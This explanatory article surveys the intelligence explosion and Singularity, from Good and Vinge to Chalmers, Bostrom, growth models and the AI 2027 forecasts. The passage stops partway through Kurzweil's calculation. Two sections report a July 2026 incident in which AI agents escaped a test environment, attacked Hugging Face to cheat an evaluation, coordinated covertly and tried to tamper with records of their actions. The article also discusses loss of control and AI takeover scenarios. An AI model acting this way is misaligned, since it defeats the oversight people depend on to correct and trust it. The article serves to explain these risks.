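# The Intelligence Explosion, the Singularity and the Disruptions That May Come Before It

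## What the intelligence explosion and the Singularity mean

An intelligence explosion is a possible event in which AI systems become so good at improving AI that years of progress happen within months or less. The Singularity is an older and looser term for a point when technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee or steer. The two ideas overlap, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. But an intelligence explosion involves a particular mechanism, in which machines design better machines. People often speak of the Singularity without any mechanism in mind.

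### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

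Good attached a condition to that last step: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as Gizmodo has pointed out, and they also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. He suggested that the machine would be worth one "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which one estimate put at £100 billion or more. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the explosion would end in either Utopia or extermination, and that the most important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

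A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and each step may take longer than the last. Good gave a reason to expect large steps in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

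### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite or well-defined value, as with 1/x at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on as people know it. He described the conversation in one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines.

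Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the Singularity to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that technology was about to create entities more intelligent than people, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued for a break with the past by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to test every solution in the real world, while people can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests faster still would leave people behind roughly as people left the animals behind. Vinge thought von Neumann's earlier remarks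 were about "normal progress", and wrote that without superhuman intelligence the world would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The futurist Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a mass audience with his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. Extrapolating from long-term trends in technological progress, he expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) treats the merger, through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces, as Kurzweil's own addition to the idea. Vinge had already listed something close to it as one of several routes to the Singularity, so it may be fairer to say that Kurzweil made the merger the end point.

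Three separate claims have come to share the word:

- **Accelerating change.** The rate of technological progress itself keeps rising, as in von Neumann's remark.
- **A horizon.** Past some point nobody's forecasts hold, because minds far better than ours will be shaping events. Vinge called it a point "where our models must be discarded".
- **A runaway loop.** AI improves AI, which improves AI further. This is Good's explosion.

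Vinge made all three claims within a few paragraphs, which is probably part of why people confuse them, but each could be true without the others. Progress could speed up for centuries along a predictable curve. A single superhuman machine could make the future impossible to predict even if it never improved itself. A loop of self-improvement could stall after a few rounds, leaving better software and a world much like the old one. The claims can also be hard to combine. Kurzweil's forecast of what will happen in 2045 fits accelerating change much better than it fits the idea of a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events.

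Some of what happens after the Singularity may still be predictable. A contributor to an online debate about Vinge's idea, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, granted that people might be like ants compared with the minds that come after, but replied that even ants can predict some of what larger creatures do. On that view, people could draw simple conclusions about how such minds would behave without understanding their thoughts, for instance from general principles of selection and evolution.

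### How developers build and improve AI

Whether a loop can run away depends on what it takes to improve AI. A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers repeatedly run text and other data through it, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. The model then attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. In 1965, Good guessed at something similar, an artificial neural network that learns from experience through positive and negative reinforcement.

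Better models come from more computing hardware and operations ("compute"), more or better data, and better algorithms. Algorithms here include the model's internal design and the training procedure. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about two and a half each year.

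Researchers find better algorithms mostly by trial and error. A researcher codes an idea, trains models with and without it, compares them, and checks whether any gain holds at a larger scale. This takes skilled labour. It also takes compute to run the experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that help with the work. A company therefore has to divide its chips between these uses and training its next big model.

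Two loops follow from this. In the software loop, AI helps to find better algorithms, which yield better AI on the same chips, and that AI then improves the algorithms further. Nobody has to manufacture anything, and a company can immediately copy an improved model onto all its machines. In the hardware loop, better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data centres, which allow still better AI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described this loop as a flywheel that was already turning. He also imagined a stronger version in which robots run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Each round of the hardware loop has to wait for construction and manufacturing, so its generation time (the time one round takes) is far longer. People who picture an explosion that takes months usually have the software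 loop in mind.

### Growth that feeds on itself

A short equation describes both loops in outline:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of the technology, for instance algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly the speed of improvement depends on A. If A rises by 1 percent, the speed rises by about p percent.

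With p = 1, the speed of improvement is proportional to the level, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of A = 1, the equation can be rearranged to dA/A² = dt. Its solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. The table also includes p = 1/2, where each improvement speeds up the next, but not enough to keep growth exponential.

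| Time t | A with p = 1/2 | A with p = 1 | A with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 2, growth reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. With p = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units, and with p = 1/2, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

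For any p above 1, A eventually becomes infinite, which is why mathematicians call such growth singular. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, this happens only at t = 10. At t = 1, A is 2.87, close to the 2.72 that exponential growth gives, so someone measuring AI progress early on could easily mistake one kind of growth for the other.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same dividing line. Below 1, growth fizzles out; at exactly 1, it is exponential; and above 1, it accelerates by itself. In their basic model of AI research, p for algorithmic efficiency is the sum of two effects, and an explosion requires that sum to exceed 1. The first is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which can be weak if the easy ideas are found first, and the second is the help that better AI gives to research.

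Hardly anyone expects growth to actually reach infinity. Chips and energy are finite, the laws of physics impose limits, and the equation is meant to describe only part of the path. The exponent can also change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues note that acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later, because a shortage of some input may weaken the feedback loop. Even a limited period of acceleration could matter a great deal. In the example above, five doublings, which multiply A by 32, take 3.5 units of time with p = 1 but less than one unit with p = 2.

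### What counts as an explosion

Authors who would all accept the equation use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Most often it means years of progress in months. Altman describes that sort of speed when he writes of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", although he does not call it an explosion there. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the mathematical case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most of their paper is about what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

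The same events can count as an intelligence explosion under one of these definitions but not under another. Suppose that automating AI research cut the doubling time of some measure of AI ability from a year to a month, and that the doubling time then stayed at a month. Years of progress would fit into months, but p would be 1 and progress would no longer be accelerating. Or suppose that p was 1.1 but that progress began at 5 percent a year. The acceleration would be self-sustaining, but it would take 200 years to reach the singular point. A prediction of "an explosion" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which definition the forecaster is using.

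"Recursive self-improvement" is used even more loosely. Cunningham and colleagues found that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity, and others only to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because each advance could be harder than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's "unquestionably".

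### Who says the Singularity has begun

Since 2025 several leaders of the AI industry have announced that the Singularity is under way or close, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Altman wrote in a June 2025 essay that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. But he described the change as gradual, "one smooth curve" along which wonders keep becoming routine. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. By July 2026 he was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

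Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, had said much the same in January 2026. LaPresse (2026) reported that he defined the Singularity as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" and believed AI was growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data. His account combines irreversibility with accelerating change. Most people who make such announcements have something to sell, and Musk made his remarks as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round.

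Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more guarded. In May 2026 he closed Google's annual product show by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, according to *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026). The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he later said people would recognise the foothills only when they looked back in ten years' time. Hassabis also said there that AI of general human ability could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. His forecast of very fast change does not require a runaway loop.

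In an August 2026 letter to investors, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence was commercial. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year and that incorporations through its company-formation service had more than doubled. These figures show a change in how people start businesses, but they have little bearing on whether AI is improving itself.

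In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He said 2026 had brought convincing evidence that this had begun, and pointed to AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also quoted Vinge on the discarded models, but his examples are all of faster science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Taken literally, that phrase describes the p = 1 case.

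Some observers define the Singularity more strictly. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. It was still pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Good's loop was also incomplete. Axios reported in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure that the next models depended on.

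## The view that self-improving AI would set off an explosion

Those who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI systems will take over the parts of AI research that people still do, and that each generation will then build a better successor sooner than people could. I. J. Good made the case in a few sentences. Later writers have spelled out what his conclusion requires, and nearly all of them rely on the assumption that a better designer must produce a proportionally better design.

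### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's argument into steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises:

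1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument allows a much wider range of dates than most predictions of a Singularity. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them.

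Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The premise looks less contentious now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

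The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. A more accurate simulation of a brain would also be no cleverer than the brain itself. Chalmers thought machine learning, which is how developers build today's AI, was probably extendible. Someone who rejects the premise has to believe that human intelligence is at the limit of what can exist, or of what people can build. Chalmers found that unlikely, since it would be odd if evolution had only recently reached such a limit.

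The third premise is Good's explosion. If AI₁ is the first AI+ and AI₀ is its creator, AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ and can therefore design a better machine than AI₀ could. That machine, AI₂, can design AI₃, and so on. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀. To keep the steps from shrinking, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this the argument's "most crucial assumption", and in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries he again called it the key issue.

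A small change to the numbers shows why. Suppose that a gain of 10 percent allows the next machine a gain of only 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is still more intelligent than the one that built it, and the sequence never ends, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. He suggested that the relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it does not tell us much about the fiftieth generation of AI, because Turing worked when computing was new and many of its easiest discoveries had yet to be made. A stronger point in Chalmers's favour is that the thesis only has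 to hold for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

The argument also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, which many researchers doubt exists. Programming ability could take its place, provided that systems that are better at programming can write systems that are better still. But an explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only to the extent that other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, rose with it. Chalmers expected enough of them to rise. He thought that if no explosion happened, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, had chosen not to build the next generation.

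### Effort, resistance and returns

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Chalmers's sequence of generations with a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, so the argument is entirely about how the two quantities will change.

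*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his reasons. Recalcitrance might be low around the human level because a single missing insight could be holding back an otherwise complete system. A machine that had learned to read could also absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. Meanwhile, optimization power would rise, at first because success attracts money and researchers. Later the project would reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. He concluded that takeoff, the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence, would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

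Suppose that optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence after the crossover. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth exponent p is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, p is 2 and growth is singular. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises at a constant rate. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on recalcitrance not rising much on the way to superintelligence, an assumption close to the proportionality thesis.

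The reading guide casts more doubt on a different assumption, that a project making fast progress must be close to the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, Google's own work speeds up by only 0.05 percent. A company can improve its own tools for a long time while depending on the rest of the world for nearly everything that goes into them. In a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson made the related point that Bostrom seems to assume the leading project keeps its innovations to itself while everyone else's tools barely improve.

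Two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance have also become weaker. Developers already train their models on much of the internet and run them on enormous amounts of hardware. A system that reached human level today would already have had the gains from both, as some members of the reading group predicted.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the same problem as one of investment. He calls the return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent the return on cognitive reinvestment, and introduces it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The important number was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, which was 1.0006 in Fermi's reactor. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team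 shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, which was time for 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

The doublings took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought the number to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken less than a second and a half. The example shows that a process can behave very differently once the return passes a threshold, and that its speed depends heavily on the length of each round. Yudkowsky did not offer it as an argument by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent.

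He then described three possible futures for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing, so a million artificial von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one.
- **Combustion.** AI joins the world economy as one more contributor. Growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to a year, but it does so gradually.
- **Explosion.** An AI gets such high returns from improving its own software, or from acquiring more hardware, that it leaves everyone else behind before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

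Yudkowsky based part of his argument for the explosion on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more natural selection. The argument assumes that what was easy for evolution will be easy for engineers, and Yudkowsky called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified".

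Yudkowsky's other argument seems stronger. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in almost everything except their own brains, which have kept the same size, speed and basic design. An AI could reinvest its gains in improving its own size, speed and design, so the growth rates of human history may be a poor guide to what it could do. This is a reason to expect higher returns, but it doesn't establish how high, which he presented as an open problem.

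### Why each round might be quicker than the last

Chalmers's sequence of machines has no dates. To argue that AI++ would follow AI+ "soon", he added that the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already built a model around that idea in 1985.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple version. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI researchers then take over, running on the computers they improve. The first doubling still takes two years. After that the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the following two years' worth in six months.

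| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | about 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

The total time, S, is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. The terms after the first add up to S/2, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. In this model, computers become infinitely fast after four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the growth equation with p = 2.

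Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also included spending in his calculation. He assumed that the price of computing power halved every four years, and that it fell at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. As computing gets cheaper, money buys more artificial scientists, who make it cheaper still. With a yearly budget large enough to buy machines equal to the whole human computer-science community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity in about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback soon matters more than the budget.

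He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid before that point. He expected a scientific community at least a hundred times as large as the human one. To convey the effect, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

This model also depends on the proportionality thesis, because it assumes that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research. Ord points out that real chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital, and that a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture. No factory could completely change its technology in 1.4 days, as the tenth doubling in the table would require. Today's proponents mostly avoid this problem by starting with software.

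### Millions of automated researchers

The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper describes the software loop in terms of labour, with better AI systems acting as a larger research workforce that builds better systems still.

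To estimate the size of this workforce, Chan and colleagues count tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a test made up of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

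10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens needed per day of work, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI of expert ability will need no more computation to run than today's models do. If doing an expert's work took a hundred times as much, the 20 million would fall to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers. Both assumptions are generous, but even 1 percent of the lowest estimate would be 20,000 researchers.

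It is harder to say how much 20 million researchers would achieve. They would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, and that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The figure is best read as an estimate of the labour that would be available only once models are good enough to do the whole job.

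The other half of the argument is that the research workforce would grow quickly. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI research is fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Ord calls models of this kind models of a "labour explosion". He thinks they may give a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

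In this version of the argument, the proportionality thesis becomes a claim about r, the returns to research effort. Using central estimates from past data, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation, if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed it. They list several possible obstacles, including shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and long training runs. They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence so far, which is a much weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably".

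An intelligence explosion could still happen if the software feedback loop were weak. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one in which AI improves both software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" one in which AI improves chip production as well. Forethought considers a full-stack explosion very likely to accelerate eventually. But both routes depend on factories, so each round of improvement would be slower than with software alone.

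### What could go wrong at that speed

Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring cures and other benefits years or decades sooner, but they also expect three kinds of harm.

Society might not keep up. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI, but in other fields defence depends on slower physical work. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. Models that can help to make biological weapons might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the problems that moderately powerful ones cause.

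People might also lose control of the AI systems. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually less expertise to fix them. A system with harmful goals could then pass those goals on to its successors. Chan and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as an early example of systems escaping containment. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. An explosion would give people much less time to respond to such incidents.

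The third danger is to the checks that governments, companies and branches of government place on one another. These work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Faster progress would make any lead larger. If progress ran at ten times today's speed, a rival three months behind would be as far behind as one that is two and a half years behind today. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might attack first. Automating the work of the state could also mean that a would-be autocrat needs fewer people to cooperate.

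These harms depend on more than fast progress in AI research. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, which would give society some warning. They also accept that even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could also speed up safety research. Competitors could catch up by copying the leader, which would help preserve the checks on power but also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

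### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known attempt to put dates on an explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. It describes how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, then offers a "race" ending in which AI destroys humanity and a "slowdown" ending in which people keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Before that, he had written a forecast of the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors on the scenario wrote that the forecast read in hindsight like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history.

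*AI 2027* describes a very fast explosion, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The authors later explained that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their median forecasts (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later.

At first, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts later. By January 2026, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

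Forecasts then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation that Kokotajlo founded, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and began to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They also changed their model to allow for the training that a software improvement needs before it takes effect, which they note made the very fastest takeoffs less likely.

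The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if this was right, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company that had reached this point would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Nine days after the update, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

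The forecasts are very uncertain, since they have moved by several years within ten months and the latest one depends heavily on a single estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The scenario's boldest claim, that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, also remains untested. Evidence that AI is helping researchers earlier than forecast would not confirm this claim, because it also depends on better AI researchers producing proportionally better successors.

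## The view that the Singularity continues a long acceleration

Good and Chalmers argued from what intelligent machines would be able to do, while other writers argue from history. For most of the past million years, the human population and the world economy grew too slowly for anyone alive to notice. Growth sped up after people began farming, and again after they industrialised. On this view, an explosion driven by AI would be the latest and largest in a series of accelerations, and it might have the same basic cause as the others.

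### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with a model that combines two old assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits the number of people, because when income rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back. The second is that more people have more ideas. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so if everyone is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

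With N for population and A for technology, the second assumption is

(dA/dt)/A = gN

where g is the research productivity of one person. For the first assumption, Kremer supposed that output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land. If about a third of output goes to the owners of land, a 1 percent improvement in technology allows the population to grow by about 3 percent before income is back where it started. Population then grows at a rate of 3gN, so twice as many people grow twice as fast. In terms of the growth exponent, p is 2, and the population would become infinite at a finite date.

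Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year. Over the whole record, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

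Other things also changed over a million years, so Kremer looked for regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If the model is right, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by Australia, where people still hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24. This is some evidence for the model, but four regions are a small sample, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

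### Hanson's growth modes

Kremer's model describes a smooth acceleration. Robin Hanson, the economist who reviewed Bostrom's book, thinks that history instead consists of long periods of steady growth and a few sudden jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this pattern to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
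|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years at present | about 60 times |

If the next jump were of similar size, output would double in three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a shorter range, from a week to a month. The difference probably comes from his preferred version of the model, in which industrial growth has not yet reached full speed and would eventually double output every 6.3 years.

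Hanson had less evidence for the date of the next jump. He counted nine doublings of the economy in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make the next jump overdue. He also treated the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, and a comparison with it puts the next jump around 2075 instead. Two past jumps, or three with a generous definition, are too few to support either estimate. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish either to be confident that the pattern will continue or to ignore it.

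Hanson was more definite about the cause, and pointed to machines that could do most mental work. Farming, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would add little to total growth. Wages make up about two thirds of income, so machines that could do most mental work would affect nearly everything, and factories could produce them much faster than people can raise and train children. His argument does not require an intelligence explosion, because the economy could speed up in this way even if machines never became more intelligent than people and AI research never sped up.

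### Kurzweil and Roodman

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the broader claim that each advance in technology provides better tools for making the next. His main evidence is the price of computing. He traced it through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and found that a new technology took over whenever an old one approached its limits. The amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and about every year by its end. Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the present, and the gaps between them shrink steadily.

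From such trends he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The sum is easy to reproduce by counting each decade at the speed reached by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

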